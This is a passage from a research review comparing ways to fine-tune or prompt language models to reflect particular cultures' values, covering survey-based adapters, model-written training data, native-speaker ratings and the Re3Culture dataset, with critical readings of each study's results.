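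When Adilazuarda and colleagues ran the ten adapters for Llama's chat version on each other's tests, only the Chinese and Spanish adapters scored highest on their own tests. The Spanish adapter also beat the matching adapter on the Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Greek, Portuguese and Turkish tests. On the Arabic tests, the Arabic adapter got 42 percent of the Spanish adapter's score.

The distinctiveness score, C-DIST, was 0.76 out of a possible 1, while the same calculation for the other cultures' tests gives an average of 0.72. The adapters were therefore only slightly better suited to their own culture than to nine others.

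An experiment in the appendix of Adilazuarda and colleagues' paper supports the same point. They trained one adapter on all ten cultures' answers together. With the chat version of Llama, it scored 34.57, compared with 27.98 for the separate adapters and 30.00 for the untrained model. The combined adapter had about ten times as many examples, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, if the home culture's answers were what mattered, adding answers from nine other cultures should not have helped this much. Li and colleagues, however, had found that specialised GPT-3.5 models did better than the combined one.

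The researchers also tested every adapter on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. Good cultural training should not change these scores. The average fell from 35.05 to 33.57 for the base version of Llama and from 45.38 to 42.78 for the chat version, although the paper describes the second change as an improvement. The differences between adapters were much larger. With the base model, the Bengali adapter scored 48.67 and the Turkish one 19.74, even though their training data contained the same questions and differed only in the answers.

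A gap like that on a science exam suggests that this kind of training is unstable, and that small differences in the data can make an adapter better or worse at taking tests, because Turkish or Bengali culture doesn't explain it. Each adapter was trained only once, so a difference of two or three points on the offensiveness tests could easily be due to chance too.

### Adding norms and encyclopedia text

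Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that the survey format was the problem. A model learns little about how people behave from the statements they agree with, and psychologists have often found gaps between what people say and what they do. The researchers therefore added two kinds of text to the survey examples.

The first addition was NormAd, an existing collection of social norms with short stories that illustrate them. In one story set in Britain, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and asks whether he needs her to leave at a certain time. The model has to say whether her behaviour is socially acceptable. The Egyptian material includes the norms that it is rude to show the sole of one's shoe and that younger people generally defer to older ones. The number of stories ranged from 27 for Korean to 239 for Arabic. The second addition was Wikipedia's general article on each culture.

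The table gives the results for the three chat models. Its figures for survey-only training differ slightly from those above because the paper reports two values each for Llama and Qwen.

| Model and training data | C-DIST | Offensiveness F1 | MMLU F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| Survey only | 0.76 | 29.61 | 42.78 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.19 | 49.02 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 40.94 | 50.43 |
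| All three | 0.76 | 38.21 | 52.61 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | | |
| Survey only | 0.81 | 39.22 | 45.31 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.25 | 47.05 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.83 | 40.01 | 55.19 |
| All three | 0.73 | 37.90 | 64.94 |
| **Qwen2.5 7B** | | | |
| Survey only | 0.92 | 48.05 | 68.32 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.00 | 68.22 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.94 | 47.67 | 67.51 |
| All three | 0.86 | 44.13 | 67.33 |

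Adding NormAd to the survey data consistently made the adapters more distinctive, though the effect was large only for Llama. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude the same about the added texts in general, but Wikipedia lowered C-DIST for Gemma and Qwen, and using all three sources lowered it further. Llama was the only chat model to improve on the offensiveness tests. Gemma and Qwen did worse than before fine-tuning with every combination of data, including NormAd or Wikipedia alone.

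Adding NormAd raised the average Llama adapter's score on its own culture's tests, relative to the best adapter, from 0.76 to 0.89, but it also raised the score on other cultures' tests from 0.72 to about 0.81. The average adapter's advantage on its own culture's tests therefore grew only from about 0.04 to 0.08. That may be a real gain in cultural specificity, but it is small, and only the Spanish adapter still came first on its own culture's tests.

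Some of the Wikipedia articles covered the wrong countries. The survey answers for English came from the United States, those for Portuguese from Brazil, and those for Spanish from Mexico and Argentina, but the articles were about the cultures of England, Portugal and Spain. Articles about Portugal are unlikely to make a model reflect Brazilian values better, and this mismatch may be one reason why the Wikipedia text had so little effect.

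On MMLU, the added text raised scores for Llama and Gemma and made little difference to Qwen. After training on NormAd alone, however, Llama's score fell to 19.63 and Gemma's to 8.07, because 72 percent of Llama's answers and 83 percent of Gemma's were invalid. The models probably retained the knowledge that MMLU tests but had started to answer in the wrong format. Putting the survey examples back in eliminated the invalid answers. The survey's main contribution to the mixture may well have been practice at multiple-choice questions.

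NormAd also trains models to recognize norms rather than make value judgments. A model fine-tuned on examples about shoes and greetings won't necessarily give the Egyptian son's duty to his mother more weight in its advice.

### Leaving the weights alone

If survey answers mostly draw out what a model already knows, changing the weights may be unnecessary. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2024) tried putting survey answers in the prompt instead. It used 237 survey statements with two possible answers each, such as whether religion is important or unimportant. It put five other statements, completed with the target country's majority answers, before each test question.

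In English and with American values as the goal, Llama 3 8B did not reliably give the majority answer to 117 of the 237 questions. The five examples improved its answers on 73 percent of those questions. Mistral and Gemini did about as well, while two multilingual models benefited less. The method also helped in other languages, though to varying degrees.

Choenni and Shutova got the best results by choosing examples that shared as many words as possible with the test question. The prompt for a question about whether men make better business executives could then include the American answer to whether men make better political leaders. Some of the improvement probably comes from copying the answer to a nearly identical question. Fine-tuned models can have the same weakness, and this method requires no training.

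Soft prompt tuning is a compromise between writing a prompt and training a model. A model converts each word of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. In a soft prompt, software chooses these lists directly, so they need not correspond to words. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) put ten such lists in front of the model's instructions and left all its weights unchanged. For a Llama model with eight billion weights, this means adjusting about 41,000 numbers. An operator can keep one soft prompt per country and switch between them.

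Their training target was even smaller than fifty averages. It consisted of a country's six scores on Hofstede's survey. Those scores exist only after a model has completed the whole questionnaire, so the usual method, which corrects the model after each answer, does not work. Masoud and colleagues used a form of trial and error called differential evolution instead:

1. Start with seven candidate soft prompts.
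2. Have the model answer the entire questionnaire with each one, and calculate its six scores.
3. Measure the average gap between those scores and the country's published scores.
4. Mix and slightly alter the candidates, keep the ones with the smallest gaps, and repeat for up to fifty rounds.

The researchers tested four small models on Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India, and the gap shrank in fifteen of the sixteen combinations. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model and Saudi Arabia, it fell from 37.1 points to 7.7. But they measured this on the same questions they had used for tuning, and they say the result doesn't show whether the change carries over to anything else. They also counted any reply that didn't fit the answer format as the middle option, so a soft prompt could reduce the gap just by getting the model to answer in the required format.

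To test the models on data not used in the tuning, Masoud and colleagues calculated each model's position on the main value scales of the World Values Survey. They compared the soft prompts with an ordinary prompt containing a few cultural examples they had written by hand. The soft prompts ordered the scales more accurately in twelve of the sixteen combinations of model and country, but this is weak evidence because there are only four scales. The ordinary prompt came closer to the country's actual values in nine of the sixteen, including all four models for Saudi Arabia.

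## Training data written by other models

The answer to a reworded survey question is short and includes no reasons or situation. The Egyptian son will describe his mother to his chatbot rather than ask how strongly it agrees with a statement about parents, so the model will have to apply what it has learned to her. Conversations, arguments and stories would be closer to his case, but paying Egyptians to write thousands of them is expensive. Language models can write them cheaply, if researchers are willing to trust that the output reflects what Egyptians think.

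### CulturePark: Lily talks to Abdul

Some of the researchers behind CultureLLM made an early attempt. Li, Teney and colleagues (2024), in *CulturePark*, had GPT-3.5 play pairs of characters who discuss survey questions. Lily comes from an English-speaking culture and takes part in every conversation. Her partner depends on the target culture, so she talks to Abdul for the Arabic data and to Javier for the Spanish. A conversation becomes training data in five steps:

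1. The researchers take a question from the World Values Survey or from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, together with the target culture's answer.
2. They put the answer in the prompt and tell Abdul to stay consistent with it. Without this instruction, Abdul contradicted Arab opinion.
3. Lily and Abdul discuss the question over several turns. Some prompts ask for more reasons or for related customs, because the characters otherwise repeat themselves.
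4. The researchers extract statements about the target culture, such as that Arabs equate their parents' happiness with their own success.
5. They drop statements that are off the topic or contradict the survey answer, group the rest by similarity, and keep one from each group.

About 4,100 survey items were expanded into 41,000 training samples for eight cultures. A desired answer may now combine the survey response "Strongly agree" with an explanation from GPT-3.5 that pleasing one's parents and elders shows respect and love.

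Li and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 for each culture and tested it mainly on collections of offensive, hateful or unwanted posts, as with CultureLLM. The trained models beat GPT-4 in five of the eight cultures, a strong result for 2024. For four cultures, the researchers also measured what each stage of filtering added (average F1 scores, higher is better):

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
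|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted statements | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After the check against the survey answer | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

The biggest gain is in Chinese, but the final Chinese score is the average of two results, 0.530 for detecting bias and 0.854 for detecting spam, and spam detection does not test values.

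In a small experiment, 24 participants learned about a culture by chatting with either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, then took Hofstede's questionnaire as an exam. Those who had used a CulturePark model came 18 percent closer to the culture's published scores than those who had used GPT-4. But only two people studied each culture with each model. Many participants also complained that GPT-4 was vague, so the CulturePark models may have taught better because they gave definite opinions.

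### CultureSPA: keeping the answers that shift

*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) presents CultureSPA, a method in which Llama 3 8B generates survey questions, answers them, and is then trained on a selection of its own answers. The method uses no human answers.

The model started from 260 World Values Survey questions and wrote 1,000 new ones on each of thirteen topics. The researchers removed 153 duplicates and badly formed questions. In one badly formed question, about how far people should be able to hold public officials accountable, some answer options had labels and others were only numbers. Llama then answered each remaining question 19 times, once with no stated background and once as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept a question for a country only if naming that country changed the answer.

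One generated question asks whether people facing a moral dilemma rely mainly on their own moral compass, on religious teachings or on the values of their community. Suppose Llama chooses the moral compass both when the prompt names no country and when it answers as a Canadian, but chooses religious teachings when it answers as a Nigerian. The filter keeps the question for Nigeria, with "religious teachings" as the desired answer, and drops it for Canada.

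This left 62,127 examples, so naming a country changed the answer just over a quarter of the time. The answer changed least often for the United States and more often for African and Asian countries. Xu and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter on all the examples and compared the model's answers with each country's most common answers in the real survey, using a score where 100 would mean perfect agreement.

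| Prompt | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Names the country | 66.22 | 67.29 |
| Also asks the model to consider similar and different cultures | 67.50 | 67.77 |
| Names the country and gives five real survey answers | 67.33 | 68.45 |
| Combines all of these | 67.66 | 69.11 |

With the simplest prompt, training raised scores by about one point on average and helped in 14 of the 18 countries. Asking the untrained model to think about other cultures raised scores slightly more. Training still added 1.45 points when combined with the best prompt, so it can improve on prompting alone.

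The filter seems to matter. When Xu and colleagues trained on the same number of randomly chosen answers, the gain was smaller. When they trained only on answers that had not shifted, the model moved away from African and Asian countries.

### CLCA: staged encounters

People learn much of their culture by watching others and taking part. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, tried to imitate this with a method called CLCA. GPT-4 adapts everyday scenes to a country, so a bar in London might become a teahouse in Suzhou. GPT-4 also gives two characters names, ages, jobs and private goals. Llama 3.1 70B plays both characters, with a prompt that draws on Hofstede's dimensions and the Inglehart–Welzel map. A model also labels each turn of their conversation with the speaker's intention and any cultural expectation behind it.

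In one published example, Zhang Qi, a 45-year-old tourist, is looking for a toilet in a busy shopping mall. Li Wei, a 35-year-old security guard, gives him directions and then offers to take him there. According to the label, the offer shows the respect that Chinese custom requires towards an older person.

To filter the conversations, GPT-4 rates each one's general quality and cultural fit, then criticises its own ratings. The researchers discard a conversation if GPT-4 is confident that either the writing or its own evaluation is bad. This would probably remove a conversation that broke down halfway. Poor cultural fit alone is not enough, so the scene in the mall would pass because it is coherent.

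The researchers ran each of 1,056 scenarios twice and kept 509 conversations, from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom. They then fine-tuned seven small models to produce both the conversations and the intentions. The test consisted of 44 World Values Survey questions on social values, which each model answered as 1,000 different respondents per country. Llama 3.1 8B improved most, and Liu and colleagues compared several kinds of training data on it:

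| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) | Answers matching the respondent's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Conversations about mathematics | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Conversations based on Wikipedia articles about the culture | 0.601 | 32.4% |
| Role-play about food, festivals, dances and music | 0.613 | 31.5% |
| Social conversations without the intentions | 0.570 | 34.5% |
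| Social conversations and intentions, unfiltered | 0.564 | 36.1% |
| Full method | 0.511 | 39.7% |

These controls are unusually good. The gain can't come just from practice at conversation, since the mathematics data barely helped. Teaching the model facts about festivals did nothing. The intentions add a surprisingly large amount, given that training on them alone had almost no effect.

None of these controls shows whether the Japanese conversations help more with Japan than the Mexican ones would. The scoring also counts refusals as wrong answers, so a model can score higher by refusing less often.

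### CAReDiO: typical and distinctive examples

*CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate example for representativeness and distinctiveness. The representativeness score is meant to avoid questions that get different answers in, say, China and the United States but concern something that hardly matters in either. The distinctiveness score is meant to avoid questions that matter a great deal in China but get the same answer in Japan and Korea.

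For representativeness, a model plays several members of the target culture, who act as raters. Each rater estimates how likely it is that the target culture is involved, before and after seeing the answer:

representativeness = average over raters of [ log p(culture | question, answer) − log p(culture | question) ]

Suppose a rater reads the Egyptian son's question and gives Egypt a probability of 10 percent. After reading an answer that tells the son to take his mother in, the rater raises the probability to 40 percent. The answer's score is log(0.40 / 0.10), or about 1.39. An answer that left the probability at 10 percent would score zero.

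To measure distinctiveness, the model also answers the question as a member of the target culture and of each comparison culture. Software turns all the answers into lists of numbers and measures whether the candidate is closer to the target culture's answer than to the others. Examples that differ from those already in the dataset get a separate bonus.

The model then writes several answers to a question in different roles, and the method keeps the highest-scoring one. Next, the model rewrites the question to make answers like that one more likely. These steps repeat until the scores stop improving.

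Yao and colleagues built datasets for 15 cultures this way. They report that as few as 200 examples were enough to align a model, and that models trained on their data consistently did better on multiple-choice and open-ended tests than models trained on earlier datasets, some of them written by people. How well the examples represent a culture depends on the simulated raters, and in these experiments the same model wrote the answers, rated them and was then trained on them.

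### The circularity objection

All four methods rely on a model to predict much of what a Nigerian or a Chinese person would say. If the model has a stereotype of Nigerians, training teaches the stereotype, and a filter can make the problem worse. CultureSPA keeps answers that changed, whether or not the change was in the right direction. CAReDiO's representativeness score rewards answers that are easy to recognise as coming from a particular culture. A reply to the Egyptian son that quotes the Quran and dwells on family honour might score very well, even though a real neighbour in Cairo might talk mostly about the rent on a bigger flat.

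The mall scene shows how this can happen without any offensive content. A security guard in Leeds might also offer to walk a lost tourist to the toilet, but the label attributes this ordinary helpfulness to Chinese deference to age, and the small model learns that explanation along with the behaviour. Liu and colleagues accept that their data may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

Model graders may then score the result highly because it matches how they would portray the culture. In CLCA, GPT-4 both adapts the scenes and judges the conversations. Models also graded CultureLLM's open-ended test and CulturePark's statements, about 81 percent of which were rated as showing cross-cultural understanding.

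This second part of the objection doesn't apply to the main results of CultureSPA and CLCA, because those tests used survey answers from real people. If the generated data had contained only fantasies about other countries, agreement with those answers should not have risen. But CultureSPA's test counts only the majority answer, which a crude stereotype can still get right.

The best direct evidence comes from a later study, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from communities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and compared their values with those that models expressed when simulating them. Naming the culture brought the models closer, but the simulations still had a narrower range of values than the people did and reflected some subgroups much more than others. Yao was also first author on CAReDiO, which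 the later paper lists among the works that rely on simulated members of a culture. The researchers didn't test the four datasets above, but those datasets consist largely of prompted simulations like the ones they did test, so they probably have similar faults.

The usual response is to base the data on surveys, as CulturePark does when it gives Abdul the real survey answer and discards statements that contradict it. This should prevent the worst errors, but it doesn't check the reasons and customs that the model adds, which make up most of the text. Yao and colleagues found in the 2026 study that people's questionnaire answers only weakly predicted what they prioritized in a concrete situation. The fact that most Egyptians want to make their parents proud may therefore be a poor guide to what they would tell a man whose mother needs care.

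Human checks are more promising. In the same study, models helped select the situations, but participants worked on a situation only if they rated it at least 4 for importance, distinctiveness and realism in their own culture. They then supplied the judgments themselves. None of the four filters above involves a member of the culture, although asking a few dozen Egyptians to read a few hundred generated examples would not cost much.

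### New values, or old ones drawn out?

In the clearest case, CultureSPA, Llama wrote both the questions and the answers, so no human opinion entered the training data. The gain of about one point must come entirely from making better use of what the model could already say when prompted. When Xu and colleagues started from 13 survey questions instead of 260, the score barely changed, from 67.29 to 67.28. CultureSPA improved slightly without native raters, but Bagheri Nezhad, whose review includes it, concludes that cultural competence often needs such raters or other carefully designed supervision.

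The same goes for CAReDiO when a model generates its own data, which Yao and colleagues describe as eliciting latent knowledge. When a stronger model writes the data, they call it distillation, meaning that the smaller model learns to imitate the larger one.

CLCA distills a larger Llama model into Llama 3.1 8B, which learned something it had not shown under a persona prompt. Prompting it to reason about culture before answering reduced divergence only about a third as much as training did, with lower accuracy. Some of what it learned may be new to the small model, but it's doubtful how much of this is cultural. Divergence fell by 0.178 for Germany and only 0.050 for China, which is odd if the training was correcting a Western bias. Qwen2.5 7B matched 44.1 percent of answers before training, more than Llama did after it. The same method left Qwen slightly worse in English, though its accuracy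 rose by 1.4 points when the questions were in the local languages. Much of Llama's improvement may therefore have come from fixing a weakness in how it answered these questions.

Only CulturePark put a large number of real people's opinions into its training data, so it had the best chance of teaching new values. The check against survey answers raised scores by just 0.01 to 0.04, but this understates the survey's contribution because Abdul's prompt already contained the answer. To measure how much the real answers matter, researchers could run the same dialogues without the survey answers, or with another culture's answers, and test the resulting models on unseen survey questions.

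## Answers and judgments from members of the culture

Researchers can ask Egyptians what they think instead of asking a model to imagine it. People can write an answer to the son's question, rate answers that models have written, or say which considerations should decide the matter. Writing takes the most time and gives the model one acceptable reply to imitate. Rating is quicker but shows only which reply the rater preferred.

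The instructions researchers give respondents also affect what a model learns. A woman in Cairo may think a good care home is the sensible choice but know that most of her neighbours would be shocked. If researchers ask her what is appropriate in Egypt, she will probably give her neighbours' view, and a model trained on her answer learns about norms. If they ask what she would do herself, the model learns about her values.

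### CARE: native speakers rate nine models

For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, along with about 31,700 rated responses. Most of the questions came from existing collections, after native speakers removed generic ones such as how many hearts an octopus has. In one large collection, only 457 of the 14,210 Arabic examples related to culture. International students then added 646 questions, drawing on social media posts about culture shock, because people abroad notice habits that locals take for granted. The questions cover things specific to a culture, opinions about those things, social norms, everyday common sense, and language, including proverbs and slang.

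Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators rated replies from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10 for how well each reply met native speakers' expectations. The Chinese and Arab annotators were university students earning $18 an hour. Nine other people rated a sample of the same replies, and their ratings agreed closely with those of the original annotators (0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

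For each question, Guo and colleagues took the highest-rated reply, A, and the lowest-rated, B. Their main training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(A) / p₀(A) ) − log( p(B) / p₀(B) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives to a reply, and p₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in the probabilities. At the start, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, the bracket becomes log 4, and with β set to 1 the loss falls to 0.22.

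The formula has no term for the reason behind the preference. If A tells the Egyptian son to take his mother in, and is also clearer and in better Arabic than B, training makes all three features more likely in the model's answers.

The researchers tested four small models from 2024 on 150 new questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 10 against a reference answer, and its scores closely tracked those of native annotators. The table gives average scores before and after DPO.

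| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.85 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.29 → 7.61 | 4.62 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.89 | 3.30 → 3.87 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.39 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that have some prior knowledge of a culture but does little for those without it. Mistral's results fit this conclusion: it hardly improved in Chinese or Japanese, and its score on questions about specifically Chinese topics fell from 3.03 to 2.43. But Llama started only slightly ahead of Mistral in Chinese and Japanese and gained more than the two stronger models in all three languages, so a weak starting score is not a reliable sign that training will fail.

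Training without native speakers' opinions produced much of the gain in Arabic but little of it in Chinese. For this comparison, the researchers trained the models on UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of English preferences about general helpfulness and honesty, translated into Arabic and Chinese. In Arabic, this raised the four models' scores by an average of 0.34 points, about three-quarters of the 0.45 gained from CARE, although UltraFeedback had roughly three times as many Arabic pairs. In Chinese, the average gain was 0.08 from UltraFeedback and 0.48 from CARE. In a smaller experiment with Llama, training only on questions about foreign cultures worked less well for the home culture than training on a mixture of home and foreign questions.

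The larger problem is that CARE is better evidence about cultural knowledge and awareness of norms than about values. Guo and colleagues left out highly controversial topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, because people's views on them differ. They kept questions like whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, to which a good reply is that some do and many don't. This selection makes the ratings more consistent but removes many questions that would show a model's values. Llama's Japanese results also suggest that scores depend on knowledge. A version of Llama with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.69 without any CARE data, and adding CARE raised its score only to 6.01.

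### Why people prefer one reply to another

Yao and colleagues (2026) checked how often people's preferences have anything to do with values. They used PRISM, an existing collection of conversations in which people choose between models' replies and explain their choices. They selected 200 users' conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values ought to matter most. A language model then sorted the users' explanations, many of which gave several reasons.

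Only 11.4 percent of people's explanations for their choices mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7 percent mentioned helpfulness, 29.5 percent factual accuracy and 17.4 percent fluency. The researchers also divided the pairs of replies into four equal groups by how much the replies differed in the values they expressed. From the most similar group to the most different, the share of explanations mentioning agreement with the user's values was 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 percent. If people were choosing mainly on values, that share should have risen as the replies differed more.

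People don't always name the values that influence them. Someone who calls a reply helpful may partly mean that it agreed with her, so the true share is probably higher than 11.4 percent. But a training program can't separate helpfulness from agreement either, since it receives only the choice. CARE's method may make this worse, because it pairs the best and worst replies to each question, and the replies came from nine models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o. Many pairs probably contrast a large model with a small one, so their replies differ in accuracy and fluency as well as cultural fit.

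Even when people write the answers themselves, their answers may not show the values behind them. Yao and colleagues describe two participants, one from Singapore and one from China, who both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about accuracy, and the Chinese participant cared most about public safety and social order. A model trained only on their conclusions would learn the same thing from both, although the two might disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

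### Re3Culture: asking people to rank their values

Yao and colleagues built Re3Culture, a dataset in which people state their priorities directly. At least 150 people took part from each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Screening questions covered nationality, residence, language, family background and the culture people identified with. The researchers then tried to include a range of ages, genders and regions, with ethnic groups instead of regions in Singapore.

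Participants first completed two standard values questionnaires. One was Hofstede's, and the other was by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divides human values into ten kinds, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Participants then worked through rounds of more specific tasks:

1. Choose a topic, such as obligations to parents, and write three to five principles about how people should behave, in order of importance.
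2. Choose a question on the topic that is important, distinctive and realistic in their own culture.
3. Pick the values that matter for this question and rank them.
4. Write an answer that follows the ranking.
5. List responses that would be inappropriate.

Participants gave their own views and separately described what their community expects. The dataset contains more than 20,000 principles and answers to more than 6,000 questions about particular situations. If Egypt were included, two people might both advise a son to have his mother move in, but one might rank her dignity above his marriage and the other might rank his marriage first.

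The researchers used the data to study whose values a dataset should include, where to look for those values, and what kind of evidence reveals them.

One study found that people from another culture are a poor substitute for members of the culture being modeled, but that a narrow group from the right culture is not much better. On Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a scale from 0 to 5, average scores differed by 0.306 points per value between groups within a culture, such as younger and older people, and by 0.354 between cultures. Averages for small groups contain more random error, which inflates the within-culture figure, so the true gap between the two figures is probably larger. Even so, a model fitted to students in Seoul could easily misrepresent older people elsewhere in South Korea.

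The study found a weak link between participants' questionnaire answers and their priorities in concrete situations. When a participant ranked one value above another in a concrete situation, their questionnaire answers predicted the order correctly about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Priorities also changed with the subject. Across the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but far less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). Participants from different cultures also considered different situations revealing. Singaporeans, for example, chose questions about religion more often than the four-country average, by about two percentage points.

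The 53 percent figure comes from a demanding test of whether a questionnaire can predict which value came first among those a participant had already picked as relevant. A questionnaire might do better at predicting which values a person would pick at all. A language model also matched participants' own labels to Schwartz's ten values, and any mistakes would push the result towards 50 percent. Still, 53 percent is very weak support for methods like CultureLLM.

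The PRISM results favour learning people's values by asking for them directly. A language model judged 95.3 percent of the written answers to be consistent with the values the participant had ranked, although participants had been instructed to follow their own rankings. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the answer unchanged, the model still judged 84.5 percent consistent, but the share of answers that clearly reflected the exact order fell from 34.9 to 12.5 percent. The ranking therefore contains information that the answer alone often doesn't show. People's rankings were also more alike within the same culture and topic than across topics or cultures, so a model might be able to apply them to new cases, but the study did not train a model on the rankings to test this.

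### Surveys, synthetic data and human ratings compared

Yao and colleagues compared these participants with three groups of models. The first group had nine large general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second had five regional models, two Japanese, two Korean and one from Singapore. The third had 22 versions of Qwen3.5-27B, each with a LoRA adapter trained for one country on one of six earlier resources. The table gives the number of training examples before the researchers set aside a tenth for validation.

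| Resource | Source of the answers | China | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | Survey respondents | 222 | 258 | 256 | 254 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey respondents | 655 | 891 | 790 | 271 |
| CultureLLM | Reworded survey items | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CulturePark | Simulated conversations | 686 | 719 | 675 | 626 |
| CAReDiO | Model-written and refined | 2,048 | 2,060 | 936 | 1,836 |
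| CARE | Replies rated by people | 1,293 | 1,053 | – | – |

The models answered both questionnaires and a set of questions about situations. They answered with no stated identity, as a member of the culture, and as a particular person with stated traits such as age and gender. The researchers then measured how far the models' value profiles were from that of the full human sample. As a benchmark, they measured the same distance for random subsets of 20 to 80 percent of the participants.

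On Schwartz's questionnaire, models with no stated identity matched every culture poorly. Role-play helped all three groups of models, including the fine-tuned ones, but each group's answers were still substantially further from the full sample's than those of the random subsets of people. The simulated answers were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults. Role-play did not consistently help on the questions about situations.

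This is the most direct comparison so far of survey-derived, synthetic and human-rated data, since all 22 models share the same base. In it, none of the three kinds of data made a model an adequate stand-in for the people themselves. The comparison doesn't establish which kind is best, and Yao and colleagues discuss the fine-tuned models as a group without concluding how the six resources rank.

A ranking of the datasets would be hard to interpret because they differ in size by a factor of up to nine for the same country, and CARE covers only two of the four countries. For the two survey resources, the researchers kept only each country's most common answer, which removes the disagreement that makes survey data valuable. For CARE, they kept replies rated 8 or higher and used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the models never learned from the lower-rated replies. The choice of method mattered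 a great deal in the original CARE experiments, where supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5's Chinese score from 7.29 to 5.40, while DPO raised it to 7.61.

The comparison also omits Qwen3.5-27B without an adapter, so it is impossible to tell how far any of the datasets moved the model. Answers with no stated identity were in English, while role-play answers were in the local language everywhere except Singapore, so some of the apparent benefit of role-play may come from the change of language. The distances in the human benchmark are also too low, because each random subset is part of the full sample it is compared with. This overlap reduces the expected distance, relative to a fresh group of the same size, by about a fifth for 30 people out of 150 and by two-thirds for 120.

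These flaws mostly affect the details. If a few hundred examples from any of the six resources had given a model a country's values, its answers should have been close to those of the country's people without it being told to answer as one of them. This matters because an Egyptian asking a chatbot about his mother won't first tell it to answer as an Egyptian.

### Choosing good data before training

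Knowing in advance which datasets will work would save a lot of money. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for measurable dataset properties that correlate with better cultural performance. They used 9 Arabic, 10 Japanese and 13 Chinese datasets, including exam questions, news, encyclopedias and social media.

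The researchers measured properties of each dataset, such as the variety of its vocabulary, how much its examples repeated one another, and how similar they were in meaning. Many of these measures rise and fall together, so the researchers used principal component analysis to combine them into a few overall scores. The first score mainly reflected similarity of meaning, the second reflected varied wording, and the third reflected something different in each language.

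Masoud and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on each dataset separately and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms. Some correlations were strong, such as 0.85 between the first score and Llama's results on one Arabic test. But with 29 tests across the three languages, three models and three scores, there were 261 correlations, and about 13 of them would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance alone. They treat the correlations as descriptive for similar reasons.

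Their second experiment is more informative. For each language and score, they chose five datasets and ranked the examples in each by an approximate version of that score. They trained one model on high-ranking examples, another on low-ranking ones and a third on the same number chosen at random. In 270 comparisons, selecting by score did better than random selection in 85, worse in 62 and equally well in 123.

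For Arabic, the third score seemed the most useful, but it is hard to use as a guide because high-ranking and low-ranking examples had similar effects. High-ranking examples helped in 9 of 15 cases and hurt in 2, while low-ranking ones helped in 8 and hurt in 3. The clearest pattern was in Japanese, where examples that ranked high on the first score helped in 8 cases and hurt in 1, while low-ranking ones helped in only 2, though five of the eight successes came from Llama. The Chinese results were weaker, and the subsets were much smaller.

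Masoud and colleagues conclude that a dataset's value depends on the language and the model being trained. The same selection could improve one model and harm another, perhaps because the models had learned different things beforehand. A simpler explanation for the lack of a general rule is that the measures describe wording and organization, not who wrote the text or what they believed. A collection of arguments about caring for parents could get the same scores as one of questions about tax.

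### What 150 people can represent

Re3Culture's total cost per participant-hour, including recruitment and management, was about $15 in China, $18.50 in South Korea and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore. At those rates, employing 150 people for ten hours each would cost $22,500 in China and $42,750 in Japan. A government could easily afford that, but many university groups could not. By comparison, fine-tuning a CultureLLM model cost about six dollars. Participants can also be hard to find. Yao and colleagues turned to local annotation companies because Prolific, a common recruitment site for academic studies, had only dozens of people available in China and in Singapore.

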